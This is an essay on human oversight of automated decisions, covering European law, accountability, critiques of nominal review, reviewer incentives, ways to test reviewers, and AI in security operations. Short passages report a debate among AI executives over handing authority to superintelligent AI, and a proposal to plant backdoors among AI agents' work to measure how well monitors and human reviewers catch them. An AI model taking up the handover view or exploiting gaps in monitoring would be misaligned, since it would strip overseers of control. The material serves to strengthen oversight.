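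The 1995 Data Protection Directive extended the idea across the European Union. France had restricted what a decision could rest on, whereas Article 15 of the Directive required member states to give people a right not to be subject to certain decisions based solely on automated processing. The right covered decisions with legal or otherwise significant effects, where the processing evaluated personal aspects such as creditworthiness, reliability or performance at work. The Directive still allowed automated decisions in connection with contracts and under national laws, often on condition that the person could put their point of view. Article 22 of the GDPR, which replaced this provision in 2018, covers automated processing more generally. Huq (2020) points out in *A Right to a Human Decision* that it also applies directly, without national legislation.

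Crootof and colleagues cite the legal scholar Lee Bygrave, who explains the European rule by arguing that deciding something important about a person from data alone treats them as an object. They distinguish a strong and a weaker form of this argument. In the strong form, having a human decide is itself a mark of respect, so an official should decide the roofer's claim even if she is more likely than the AI to get it wrong. Improving the AI cannot defeat this argument. But in the benefits office, following it leads to 600 extra wrong decisions a year, and a claimant who loses his income through an official's mistake may not feel respected. Crootof and colleagues accept that protecting dignity sometimes has to be balanced against other harms, including other harms to dignity.

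In the weaker form, the human matters because she can take account of unusual circumstances, explain the decision and let the claimant contest it. Huq retells the story of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only because one conscientious person looked into it. The roofer needs someone like that so he can explain about his sister.

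Huq is nevertheless sceptical of a general right to a human decision. He considers four possible justifications: accuracy across the population, the individual's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, the quality of the state's reasoning, and harm to wider society. He finds that none of them supports a general right. In most cases he would favour a court-enforceable right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". That would let people challenge a badly built system, but it would not help the roofer much. The office's AI may perform well over 10,000 claims and still be wrong about him, because the fact that matters is missing from his file.

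Huq also argues that claims to a human decision are about when a human becomes involved, since people design and deploy the machine in any case. For the roofer, a human is useful after the AI has refused him and he has objected. Hearing only those who object also makes review far more likely to reduce errors. Suppose the AI refuses 4,000 claims, 300 of them wrongly, and 600 of the refused claimants ask for a hearing, including 200 of the 300. The official sees two correct refusals for each wrong one, so her review reduces errors if she is more than twice as likely to reverse a wrong refusal as a right one. The claimants also bring her evidence that the AI never had.

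This arrangement does not help the 100 people whom the AI wrongly refused and who did not ask to be heard. People may not ask because they do not know that there has been a decision. In Michigan, MIDAS sent questionnaires to mailboxes that people often did not check, and when they did not respond, it began taking money from their wages and tax refunds.

Another problem with the weaker form is that an AI system could interview the roofer itself, ask who looks after him and change its own decision. If it did this better than a tired official, the roofer could no longer demand a person by arguing that only a person would listen. He would need the strong form of the argument or a different one, such as the need for someone to answer for the result.

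In security, the hearing argument is stronger when the person affected has more at stake. A payroll clerk whose account the software locks at two in the morning needs a quick way to reach someone who can unlock it. An employee who faces dismissal because of an insider-threat score has a claim to a proper hearing first.

### Someone to answer for it

Anyone harmed by a decision can reasonably demand that someone explain it, put it right and, if necessary, face a penalty. A computer program cannot lose its job or pay damages. Crootof and colleagues describe the fear that people will delegate difficult decisions to algorithms to avoid responsibility for them. Greater accuracy does not address this concern, because a person harmed by a mistake has the same complaint however many other mistakes were made.

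The main objection to this argument is that the wrong person may be held responsible. Madeleine Elish, who studies the social effects of automation, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this problem. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, a person with little control over a failure may absorb the blame for it, which protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator". Crootof and colleagues, who quote this passage, add that the operator shields the people who designed, bought or deployed the system, some of whom may have been better able to prevent the accident.

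They apply the idea to the destroyer USS John McCain, which collided with another ship in 2017, killing ten sailors. Its new navigation system had been prone to errors, so the captain used it in manual mode. He did not know that this removed safeguards and let helmsmen transfer steering control to one another without realising it. A notice on the screen showed which station was steering, but the type was so small that neither helmsman noticed that the wrong station had control. The Navy charged the captain with homicide and committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the system on its destroyers. According to Crootof and colleagues, American judges also regularly hold a human in the loop liable for accidents involving robots, rather than the people further away who made the relevant decisions.

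The benefits office could easily create a crumple zone. Suppose its managers require an official to sign every AI decision and give her four minutes for each. She signs the refusal of the roofer's claim. He goes back to work because he needs the money, has a seizure on a roof and falls. Investigators find her signature on the form, but not the names of the managers who set the time limit.

Defenders of the accountability argument reply that anyone held responsible must also have authority and time. Crootof and colleagues write that a person may legitimately answer for a decision if they have "the power, information, judgment, and time" to make it. These conditions are close to those that Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight, and they would excuse the official with four minutes. The AI Act only partly requires these conditions, since Article 26 sets no minimum time.

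The reply is sound, but it requires much more staff time. Spending four minutes on each claim takes about 670 hours a year, whereas spending half an hour takes 5,000 hours, or roughly three full-time officials. An employer that wants only a signature will be tempted to choose the shorter review, so the rule has to make the employer answer for the decision in the official's place if it did not give her enough time. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) supports this approach with a taxonomy of how such arrangements fail. Many of the failures are outside the human's control, and the paper recommends that the law assign responsibility according to how effective each arrangement can be, without making the human a scapegoat.

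If responsibility follows control, the argument no longer supports requiring a person to sign every decision. The head of the office chose the system, knows its error rate and decides how many staff to employ, so she can answer for its 400 mistakes without having read the files. The official who hears the roofer's appeal can answer to him for the outcome.

### Who governs

The democratic argument is more about who has the right to decide than how well they decide. Its premises are that people should be ruled only through institutions they can influence and change, and that deciding well does not by itself give anyone the right to rule, whether they are a wise autocrat or a wise machine. Some scholars add that people who make decisions should be subject to the same kind of decisions themselves. The official who refuses the roofer a disability benefit may fall ill next year and need to claim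 it herself, which an AI never will. On this view, being subject to the same rules is part of what makes the official and the roofer equals.

People may use their control in ways that make decisions less accurate. Flint, Michigan, had a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. Huq recounts that the city stopped using it in 2018 under community pressure and returned to human judgement, which found defective pipes at a far lower rate. The democratic argument implies that the city was entitled to make that choice, even if the choice was a mistake.

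Leaders of AI companies argued over the same premises in November 2026. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, an article for the news site Axios, Mills (2026) reported that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI. Such systems would far surpass human intelligence. Proponents of this view argue that people would be irrational, and perhaps immoral, to keep control once AI had proved better than humans at work such as curing diseases and averting disasters. They compare keeping control in that situation to people continuing to drive once self-driving cars are safer.

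Mills linked this view to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February, Amodei had said of decisions that lives and safety depend on that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. He had also said that there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if humans made worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that society should not accept a "handover" to AI, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had often advocated human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

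Amodei answered the same day. In the Newsweek report *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Castro (2026) quotes him as calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, in which greater efficiency would not justify giving up self-determination. In his view, Axios had blurred the difference between AI governing society and AI completing a task from start to finish, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He thought even task automation might have to slow or stop in some circumstances, for example if AI helped build its successors without adequate human supervision.

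Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) observed that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks. Amodei also accused unnamed rivals of using phrases such as "human control and agency" to position themselves, without substantially changing what they built. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with Amodei. All these executives work for companies that sell increasingly autonomous systems, and Castro suggests that they differ less in practice than their rhetoric implies.

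Amodei's distinction works for separating a car from a parliament, but it is less useful for benefits decisions. Deciding the roofer's claim is a task that an AI could complete from start to finish, but it is also an act of government, because the state is deciding whether a citizen will have money to live on. Much of government consists of tasks like this.

It may be more useful to ask who sets the rules and can still change them. Suppose parliament defines disability, the benefits office publishes how its AI applies the definition, courts can overturn the results, and the office keeps enough trained staff to decide claims without the AI. People still govern in that case, although nobody reads most of the files. If nobody can explain what definition the AI applies, and the office can no longer pay benefits without the AI, people have lost much of their control even if an official signs every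 decision.

Democracies also limit terms of office, divide authority and let courts review what officials do, rather than rely on the good character of whoever holds power. Democratic theorists call this institutionalised distrust. A legislature could apply it to the people who oversee AI as well as to the AI. It could require the benefits office to show by experiment that its reviewers improve decisions, to publish how often they reverse the AI, and to have several people decide difficult appeals. It could also make the office change its outside auditors every few years, so that they don't treat it leniently to keep its business, though new auditors would know less about the system. The AI Act's two-person check on biometric matches partly follows this approach, because a careless or corrupt officer cannot confirm a match alone.

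The democratic argument is weaker for a private firm's security team. A firm that runs a malware filter isn't exercising public authority, and it has enough control if it can adjust the filter or switch it off. The argument is stronger when a government uses similar software to lock citizens out of the website where they claim benefits.

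## The case that oversight requirements give false assurance

Critics of oversight requirements usually share the aims of those who defend them, but they doubt that human overseers can do what the law expects. They also worry that an ineffective safeguard can do more harm than none, because it makes a bad system look safe enough to use.

The best-known statement of this position is *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021; final version 2022). Ben Green, a public policy scholar at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms and found three approaches. Some policies restrict solely automated decisions, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Others let an algorithm advise officials and stress that they may disregard it. The rest require the human contribution to be "meaningful".

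In Green's view, these policies all assume, without checking, that people can oversee algorithms effectively. An agency can satisfy a ban on solely automated decisions by adding someone who does very little. Letting officials disregard an algorithm's advice helps only if they disregard it when it's wrong. Requiring meaningful input at least rules out rubber-stamping, but it is no evidence that a conscientious, trained official who is given an explanation will catch the errors.

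### From weak reviewers to bad systems

Green makes two main claims: people cannot do what the policies ask of them, and the policies therefore legitimise flawed systems. Step by step, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Oversight protects people from a bad algorithm only if overseers notice its mistakes and correct them without adding too many of their own.
2. In the roles that the policies create, people generally cannot do this reliably.
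3. Governments and courts nevertheless treat the presence of an overseer as a reason to allow algorithms they would otherwise question.
4. The policies therefore help flawed algorithms into use and leave the flaws in place.
5. When an algorithm does harm, its vendor and the agency can blame the overseer.

Green uses research on how people work with algorithms to support the empirical claim about what people can do. The claim about legitimacy is harder to test because it depends on what a government would have done without the requirement.

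Suppose the benefits office decides 10,000 disability claims a year, and its officials get 10% of them wrong. A vendor offers it a cheap AI system that gets 15% wrong. Parliament would never let such a system decide alone, but it agrees once the vendor promises that an official will review every decision. If the officials catch one in ten of the AI's 1,500 errors and add none, the office makes 1,350 wrong decisions a year. Without the promise of review, it would have kept its old procedure and made only 1,000. If parliament would have bought the system even without review, the same review would have been a small improvement, cutting the errors from 1,500 to 1,350.

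Green's examples come from courts and policing. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected a challenge by Eric Loomis and let judges consider a commercial score of a defendant's risk of reoffending when sentencing. It relied partly on judges' discretion to weigh the score against other information. In Detroit, police arrested Robert Williams for theft after face recognition software wrongly matched him to the thief. The police chief blamed poor investigative work, which made the overseers a "moral crumple zone", meaning they took the blame for the software's error. Courts and agencies used the human as a justification or an excuse in these cases, but the cases don't show that Wisconsin would have banned the score, or Detroit the software, without a human overseer to point to.

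### Making the institution prove it

Green would replace human oversight with "institutional oversight" as the main way of regulating government algorithms. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision and give empirical evidence for any human oversight it proposes. The public would then review both, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only after democratic approval.

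The benefits office would have to explain why software that reads files is suitable for claims that may depend on facts missing from the file, such as that the roofer's sister looks after him during his seizures. It would also have to test its reviewers, with a realistic caseload, on claims for which specialists had already established the right answer. If the reviewers made the results worse, the office could not present them as a safeguard. It could still argue for using the AI without them, since the proposal requires evidence only for the oversight an agency intends to rely on, but it would have to do so in public.

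This is a demanding standard, and it favours the agency's existing practice. While the office gathers evidence about an AI that would make 400 errors a year, its officials go on making 1,000, though nobody ever had to prove that they were good enough. A fair trial would therefore also test officials working without the AI. The democratic stage has no obvious equivalent in a private company, which doesn't consult the public about its malware filter, but a company can gather evidence about its reviewers as easily as a government can.

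### The nominal human

A vendor who promises human review may sincerely believe it works. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) concerns organisations that have less reason to find out whether it does. The term is modelled on "greenwashing" and describes language that presents a system in the best light without disclosing its possible downsides.

The main target of this criticism is the phrase "human in the loop". In early robotics, it described a real circuit in which sensors sent information to a controller, which sent instructions back to the machine. A person could be part of that circuit. In everyday speech, keeping a colleague in the loop means keeping her informed, usually without expecting her to act. An organisation can therefore use the phrase to suggest control when its staff only receive information.

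Organisations can benefit legally from this ambiguity, because a nominal reviewer can help them avoid a rule as well as deflect blame after something goes wrong. A rule that covers only solely automated decisions may not apply if the organisation names a human participant. Wilson and colleagues also point to the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have excluded systems in which a human played a role. The proposal, which the Commission withdrew in February 2025, gave companies a reason to mention a human without saying what the human did.

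*Humanwashing* makes an argument about incentives and does not measure how common the practice is. Better evidence comes from Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which asked employers how they used automated recruitment tools. According to the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, most employers believed the tools only supported decisions, because hiring managers reviewed the scores and chose the candidates. But the evidence indicated that in practice the tools were making solely automated decisions. In one case study, a manager trained to review every score looked closely at candidates marked green and only glanced at those marked red before rejecting them.

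The successful candidates in that case may have received real human consideration while the rejected ones did not, yet the employer could truthfully say that its process included a human. Britain's new test of meaningful human involvement partly closes this loophole. The ICO lets employers either give every candidate meaningful consideration or apply the legal safeguards for automated decisions. It also rejects the argument that designing the scoring counts as human involvement, because the design was done long before any particular candidate applied.

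Many of these employers seem to have misled themselves as much as others. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the broader term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that appear to maintain control while weakening it in practice. Wilson and colleagues suggest asking what effect the human has on decisions and what work has been done to show that effect. If no effect is evident, they consider the arrangement likely to be humanwashing.

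### Why a reviewer might agree

A competent, attentive reviewer can still have good reasons to approve a decision she thinks is wrong. Suppose the benefits official needs half an hour to read a claim properly. If the AI is right 96% of the time, she must read 25 claims on average to find one error, which takes more than twelve hours. At four minutes each, she can clear all 25 in under two hours. A manager who counts cleared claims will think the careful official is slow and won't see the error she found.

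Blame can push her the same way. If her managers blame her equally for reversing a correct decision and for approving a wrong one, she should reverse whenever she thinks the AI is more likely wrong than right. If they blame her four times as much for a mistaken reversal, she protects herself by reversing only when she is more than 80% sure the AI is wrong.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, has collected examples of such pressure. Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, software compared welfare recipients' declared income with tax records and generated debt notices. According to the EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), many employees failed to review the notices properly, partly because their targets put volume before accuracy. In Poland, an algorithm sorted job seekers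 into three categories that determined how much help they received. Advisers had the authority to change a classification, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited this because they feared scrutiny from above.

American health insurance offers an even clearer case. NaviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth, used an algorithm to predict how long patients would need rehabilitation in a nursing home. The company called the prediction a guide, but the health news site STAT found that staff were pressured to follow it almost exactly or be fired, according to the Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI*. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT's 'Denied by AI' series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024) reports that managers first set a target of keeping stays within 3% of the predicted number of days and later tightened it to 1%. The 1% target allowed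 a difference of less than five hours on a predicted stay of 20 days.

Employees who argued that patients needed longer could see the error, so automation bias doesn't explain what happened to them, and training them to distrust the algorithm would not have helped. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes the principle that overriding a system should not harm the careers of people measured on throughput. Paying a bonus for each override would be no better than penalizing overrides, because it would give reviewers a reason to reverse correct decisions. Managers would have to judge a sample of reviews by whether the final decision was right.

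### What the critics of Green can answer

Green wrote before the EU adopted the AI Act, and the Act's defenders can say that Article 14 takes account of his criticism because it requires oversight to be effective and mentions automation bias. But a law can require effective oversight without making it possible. Green disputes that it is possible, so the defenders need evidence that the required oversight works in practice.

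Compliance with oversight requirements is difficult to check. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, examine how hard it is to enforce a duty to make people aware of a psychological tendency, and propose that technical standards refer to the state of research on it. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, warn that without concrete, testable standards, virtually any implementation could count as compliant. An auditor can confirm from an attendance list that the benefits official took a course on automation bias, but not that she resists it. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, similarly argues that Article 14 requires a capability regulators cannot readily observe, so they look at procedure, which is a poor proxy. Bauer runs a compliance firm and has an interest in the problem, but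 the argument doesn't depend on that.

Green's claim that human oversight legitimizes flawed systems is weaker when applied to the AI Act. Providers of high-risk systems must also meet requirements on accuracy, data, robustness and risk management, and they cannot leave the high-risk category simply by adding a reviewer. They therefore have less to gain from a nominal reviewer than they would under a rule that exempts decisions with human involvement. The overseers may still be unable to deal with the risks that the other requirements leave.

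Another reply is that bad oversight is a reason to design better oversight. The failures at Robodebt and naviHealth had identifiable causes that managers could have removed. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) treats the design of the overseer's work as a critical and overlooked part of the problem, alongside the interface. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* adds criteria for choosing overseers, including competence, knowledge and moral character.

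Green's alternative allows for all of this, but it puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the improved design. The benefits office would meet that burden if it gave its officials more time and a better screen, then showed that they caught more errors. Promising these improvements would not be enough, because the public trusted the last design on the basis of similar promises.

Some tasks may also be impossible to oversee, however well the oversight is designed, because the operator has no independent way to tell whether the answer is right. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed in 1983 that organisations install automation because it does a job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is working. She called this "an impossible task" when the operator must verify in real time that the computer is following its rules correctly.

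The reply about appeals is stronger. If governments gave up human oversight, the roofer might have nobody to tell about his sister. Green's objection to routine review does not refute the case for a hearing, where the claimant chooses which decision to dispute and brings new evidence. His proposal also does not require an agency to abolish hearings.

But an appeal can become a formality too. Physician reviewers at naviHealth deferred to the algorithm even when employees argued that a patient needed more time. An agency that relies on appeals to correct its system's errors should have to show that appeals do correct them, and that people who are wrongly refused know how to appeal.

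### Evidence a regulator could ask for

A regulator who accepted Green's point could ask an organisation what share of errors its reviewers catch, instead of asking for a reviewer's name. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on deploying AI agents in businesses, treats the success rate of human review as something to measure or to state openly as an assumption. If the benefits office claimed that its officials would catch mistakes, it would then have to say how many.

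Planting errors is one way to measure this. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) points out that American regulators already require comparable tests in other fields. The Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' X-ray displays to see how often they notice. Clinical laboratories must process real patients' samples alongside test samples whose results the regulator knows but has not disclosed. Pistillo and colleagues, who work at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, propose planting flaws, such as a backdoor in code, among the work of AI agents inside AI companies, then measuring how many get past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers.

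Those companies rely heavily on human reviewers whose performance nobody has publicly measured. Pistillo and colleagues report that monitoring software at Anthropic flags roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week, and that people review about 50 of them. Outside testers have planted failures to test the automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI, but nobody has published a comparable test of the reviewers.

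A perfect score on a test with only ten planted errors proves little, because a benefits official who catches 80% of errors will still catch all ten about one time in nine. The test must also include correct decisions, because an official who reverses every decision will catch every planted error.

Even a good test probably overstates how well reviewers perform, because people behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. Planting errors at unpredictable times during ordinary work would reduce this problem, provided the office stops them before they affect a claimant. Doing this regularly may also keep reviewers alert. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) includes this practice for both purposes, on condition that it does not harm operators' performance or affect individuals.

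Records of overrides take less work to collect and can expose a reviewer who does nothing. If the AI makes 400 errors in 10,000 decisions and officials reverse ten, they have caught at most 2.5% of the errors. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which deals with AI in software security, proposes this comparison between the override rate and the machine's measured error rate. The comparison is less reliable for showing that a reviewer is effective. An official who reverses half of the wrong decisions and 3% of the right ones makes 488 reversals, which looks close to the AI's 400 errors, but leaves more decisions wrong than the AI would alone. To detect this, a regulator would need to have someone re-examine a sample of the reversals, which is easier if reviewers record their reasons. In its audit toolkit *Human review*, the ICO expects organisations to log both the reversals and the reasons.

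Workload is the easiest item to inspect. The EDPS checklist includes setting a maximum quota for each shift and giving operators no other work while they oversee a system. A regulator could compare the time officials spend on a claim with the time a competent official needs. If the usual review takes four minutes and a proper one takes thirty, the regulator has evidence that the reviews are inadequate, without having to plant errors as a test.

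The EDPS offers its checklist to EU institutions as a voluntary self-assessment, not a test of legal compliance. Full trials would be expensive for a small employer. As a compromise, Langer and colleagues suggest that auditors start with a checklist and require an empirical test when the answers are not clear enough. Regulators could reserve the most rigorous trials for systems whose mistakes do serious or irreversible harm.

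They would also have to decide what to do about a poor result. The EDPS warns that a system needing frequent human intervention to work correctly should be fixed before it goes into production. If the system works well but its reviewers do not, the organisation could redesign the review and test it again, or stop counting the review as a safeguard. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* argues similarly that if an analyst has less time to approve a security action than a competent reviewer would need, the organisation should let the system act within limits set in advance rather than wait for her approval.

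## The case for AI as one part of people, process and technology

People who defend computer networks were debating how much of the work to automate long before any legislature required human oversight of AI. Many of them now apply the same reasoning to AI, which they regard as another kind of automation, useful for some parts of the job and poor at others. They think an organisation should use it alongside trained staff and agreed procedures. They would accept Green's point that adding a reviewer achieves little by itself, and their answer is to design the whole arrangement, including the reviewer's role.

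### A formula and its changing ratio

Schneier (2013), in *People, Process, and Technology*, recalls that he popularised the formula in 1999, when he founded Counterpane Internet Security. Most security at the time consisted of technology alone, and he wanted organisations to treat staff and procedures as parts of the system too. In the same blog post, he accepts part of the case for automation.

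The idea is older than its use in security. Dolfing (2020), in *People, Process, Technology (In Exactly That Order!)*, traces it to a model of organisations that Harold Leavitt proposed in 1965. The model had four parts: tasks, structure, technology and people. According to *Leavitt′s Diamond and the Flatter Library*, the four depend on one another, so an organisation that changes only one or two of them runs into problems. The three-word formula leaves out that claim, which is probably the most useful part for a firm buying AI. For example, a firm that installs an AI triage tool but keeps its old rota and procedures has changed only the technology.

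In 2014 Schneier added that the mix of people, process and technology varies with the kind of work. Protection, such as a firewall that blocks unwanted traffic, is almost all technology. Detection needs all three in roughly equal parts. People do most of the response to an attack, with critical help from process and technology. In the payroll clerk's case, software checks her password without human help, an analyst follows a procedure to investigate the software's alert, and people play the main part in deciding whether to lock her account.

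Schneier thought people could not be removed from incident response because no two incidents are alike. Networks, attacks and regulations differ from one organisation to the next, and political and economic considerations often matter more than technical ones. He quoted the usability researcher Lorrie Faith Cranor, who had advised designers to keep humans out of the loop whenever possible and to support the people they could not feasibly replace. He called the first recommendation sage advice but thought incident response required the second.

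These ratios are Schneier's judgement as a practitioner. He gave no measurements to support them, and they describe the tools of 2014. His account of what responders do remains more relevant than the ratios, because any replacement for responders would have to do the same work.

Schneier described the work as an OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act). John Boyd, a US Air Force strategist, devised the idea for fighter pilots, who go through these steps continuously and gain an advantage by completing them faster than their opponent. At the manufacturing firm, the analyst observes the foreign sign-in and the forwarded mail. She orients herself by working out what they mean for this firm, which depends on whether it has just opened an office in that country, or is planning layoffs that might lead an employee to copy documents. Schneier thought such facts often mattered more than the attack's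 technical details.

Deciding involves knowing who has the authority to lock a payroll account, getting that person the facts quickly, and keeping a record that will stand up before a regulator or a court. To act, the analyst needs access to whichever system the thief has reached. Nobody can predict which one, so Schneier wanted responders to have broad access to the network, with audits as the main safeguard. He also wanted them to practise repeatedly.

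### Certainty, adversaries and orchestration

In *Security Orchestration for an Uncertain World* (2017), Schneier used this description to argue against replacing responders. He had just visited a trade show where companies were selling software that they said would replace them.

His first premise is that you can automate only what you are certain about. He wrote that automation works in antivirus software, firewalls, patch management and authentication because those systems are right almost all the time and the industry has developed ways to deal with their errors.

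The second premise is that attackers adapt to automation, which is fixed. If the thief learns that the firm's software locks any account used from abroad, he can connect through a computer in the clerk's home town. Responders are therefore never certain what they face, and a response chosen in advance may be wrong.

Vendors at the show promised that more data would remove the uncertainty. Schneier compared this to American military thinking in the 1990s, when strategists expected satellites, drones and battlefield sensors to replace the fog of war with near-perfect information. In Afghanistan and Iraq, US forces found large gaps in what they could collect and coordinate. More data also doesn't guarantee understanding, since the firm could log every sign-in for a year and still not know that the clerk is on holiday.

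He concluded that tools should make responders more effective. This affects managers as well as engineers, because the people closest to an uncertain situation need the freedom to act. On this view, the night analyst should be able to lock an account without first waking the head of security.

Schneier calls this arrangement orchestration, which he describes as "computer automation where it works, and human coordination where that's necessary". In the clerk's case, software would gather the facts, and the analyst would handle the uncertain step by ringing the clerk and deciding what to do. Software would then lock the account, end any open sessions and cancel the forwarding rule on every system at once.

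Schneier states the first premise too strongly. Antivirus software can never establish with certainty that a file is malicious. His own examples suggest a looser test, that errors are rare and someone can repair them. Some responses might pass this test. For example, an analyst can unlock an ordinary account in minutes, so a firm could reasonably automate the lock even if the software's detections are only fairly reliable. Schneier partly allowed for this by accepting that organisations can automate actions once people understand what is happening. Defenders of autonomous security AI go further and say that AI has made the premise obsolete.

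A newer argument for keeping people in the response depends less on how capable the software is. Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), opens the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026) with the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' problems are political. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, describes the argument Chismon builds on it. An exploit either works or doesn't, so an attacker's software gets a clear signal of success, but defensive work often gives no such signal. Defenders also act on the live systems they are protecting, so a bad firewall rule can cause the disruption they wanted to prevent. Chismon concludes that a human has to weigh each action and answer for it. He wrote that some directors would see little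 difference between an attack that takes down the company's systems and a botched defence that does the same, except that the board can't reprimand an attacker.

Analysts lack this signal too. An analyst who locks the clerk's account may not learn for days whether there was a thief. But she knows what the business cannot do without, and the board can question her. This makes her review valuable before a firewall change that could stop the production line. Her review is much less valuable when the software moves one suspicious email out of an inbox, and checking every such action would use up the time she needs for the firewall.

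### What treating AI as automation commits a firm to

In May 2026 the cyber security agencies of Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain endorsed this approach in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. They describe AI systems as fundamentally IT systems and advise organisations to manage AI security within their existing frameworks instead of building a separate discipline.

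That can sound like a way of playing AI down, but it asks a good deal of a firm. Engineers who run automation well know what it is for, who looks after it and what to do when it breaks. The same habits, applied to an AI system, come to six commitments:

- The firm defines the task narrowly enough to tell whether the system has done it. "Sort reported emails" is a task in this sense, and "keep our email safe" is not.
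- It names an owner who can change the system or turn it off. Patel and Weinbaum, in *When machines judge without knowing*, warn that responsibility becomes diffuse when organisations automate decisions without making clear who is accountable for them.
- It sets limits on what the system may touch, and tests how often it goes wrong within them.
- It keeps logs that let someone reconstruct what the system did and on what information.
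- It makes sure that staff can reverse the system's actions, and chooses reversible actions where it can.
- It keeps a manual fallback, including people who still know how to do the work.

The agencies add that a firm should first ask whether it needs the task at all. Reducing or abolishing a low-value process may carry less risk than giving it to an AI agent.

### Sorting phishing reports

Staff at the manufacturing firm can press a button to report an email they distrust. They report about 1,000 a week, of which perhaps 50 are phishing, messages that try to trick the reader into giving away a password or money. If an analyst spends five minutes on each report, checking them all takes 83 hours, more than two full-time analysts work in a week. The firm decides to have an AI system sort them.

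The technology supplies speed. The system checks the text, sender and links of each message, and closes the report if it rates the message as very likely harmless. Before the launch, the firm tests it on 500 old emails that analysts had confirmed as phishing, and it wrongly closes 20 of them, or 4%. In live use it closes 700 reports a week. If it still wrongly closes 4% of phishing reports, about two of those 700 would be real attacks. The remaining 300 reports go to an analyst and take her 25 hours.

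The process sets out what the system may do and what staff do. The system may quarantine a suspicious message but may not delete it, because an analyst can release a quarantined invoice but cannot always recover a deleted one. If an employee has already typed her password into a fake page, the procedure sets out who rings her and who resets the password, including at five on a Friday afternoon. When the system fails, every report goes back to the analysts, who can't read 1,000 a week, so they start with those from payroll and purchasing.

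The process should also include a check on the closed reports. If the analyst rereads a random 70 of the 700 each week, she will spend about six hours and find, on average, one missed attack every five weeks. If the system got worse and the misses doubled to four a week, she would still find only one every two and a half weeks, and the firm would need months to tell the change from bad luck. With little extra effort, ordinary software could also reopen any closed report that shares a link or sender with a message that an analyst later confirms as phishing.

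People know things that the messages don't contain. An employee in purchasing knows that a strange invoice comes from a supplier the firm took on last week. The system's owner has to decide whether missing two attacks a week is tolerable, given that tightening the threshold would send the analyst more mail. The employees who report the messages are also part of the system, and they may stop reporting if nobody ever tells them what came of their reports.

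Morale is another argument for combining AI with people. In teiss' *Human-first AI is essential for cyber-defence*, an article by an adviser at the software company Tanium, Duncan Hayes of the financial firm Hargreaves Lansdown says that security professionals enjoy solving interesting problems more than sifting through endless alerts. That is plausible, but at many firms junior analysts learn by handling the easy alerts. If AI handles those alerts instead, the firm has to find another way to train the people it relies on for manual fallback.

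### What the agencies want a person to approve

Official guidance explains how to apply this approach, though none of it is binding. In December 2025, the lead cyber security agencies of the United States and Australia, CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate, published principles for using AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and valves. Agencies from Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Britain helped write them.

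The principles cover AI that runs a plant as well as AI that monitors it. The agencies want operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, and they write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". Where AI changes a plant's control logic, they want a person to step in at certain points, such as when a reading passes a safety threshold or a second sensor gives a conflicting reading. They single out active control because problems can escalate before the operators notice them.

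At the waterworks, this would let an AI system predict when a pump will fail and recommend maintenance through the plant's usual procedure for approving changes. Letting it alter the chlorine dose would require much more caution. Every AI-enabled process also needs a way to return to manual control or conventional automation, and the operator should decide in advance how poor the AI's performance must be before the plant switches back. The agencies recognise that people lose skills they no longer use, so they suggest training staff to check the AI against other evidence, including separate sensors and their own senses. An engineer could then recognise a struggling pump by its sound, without relying on the software.

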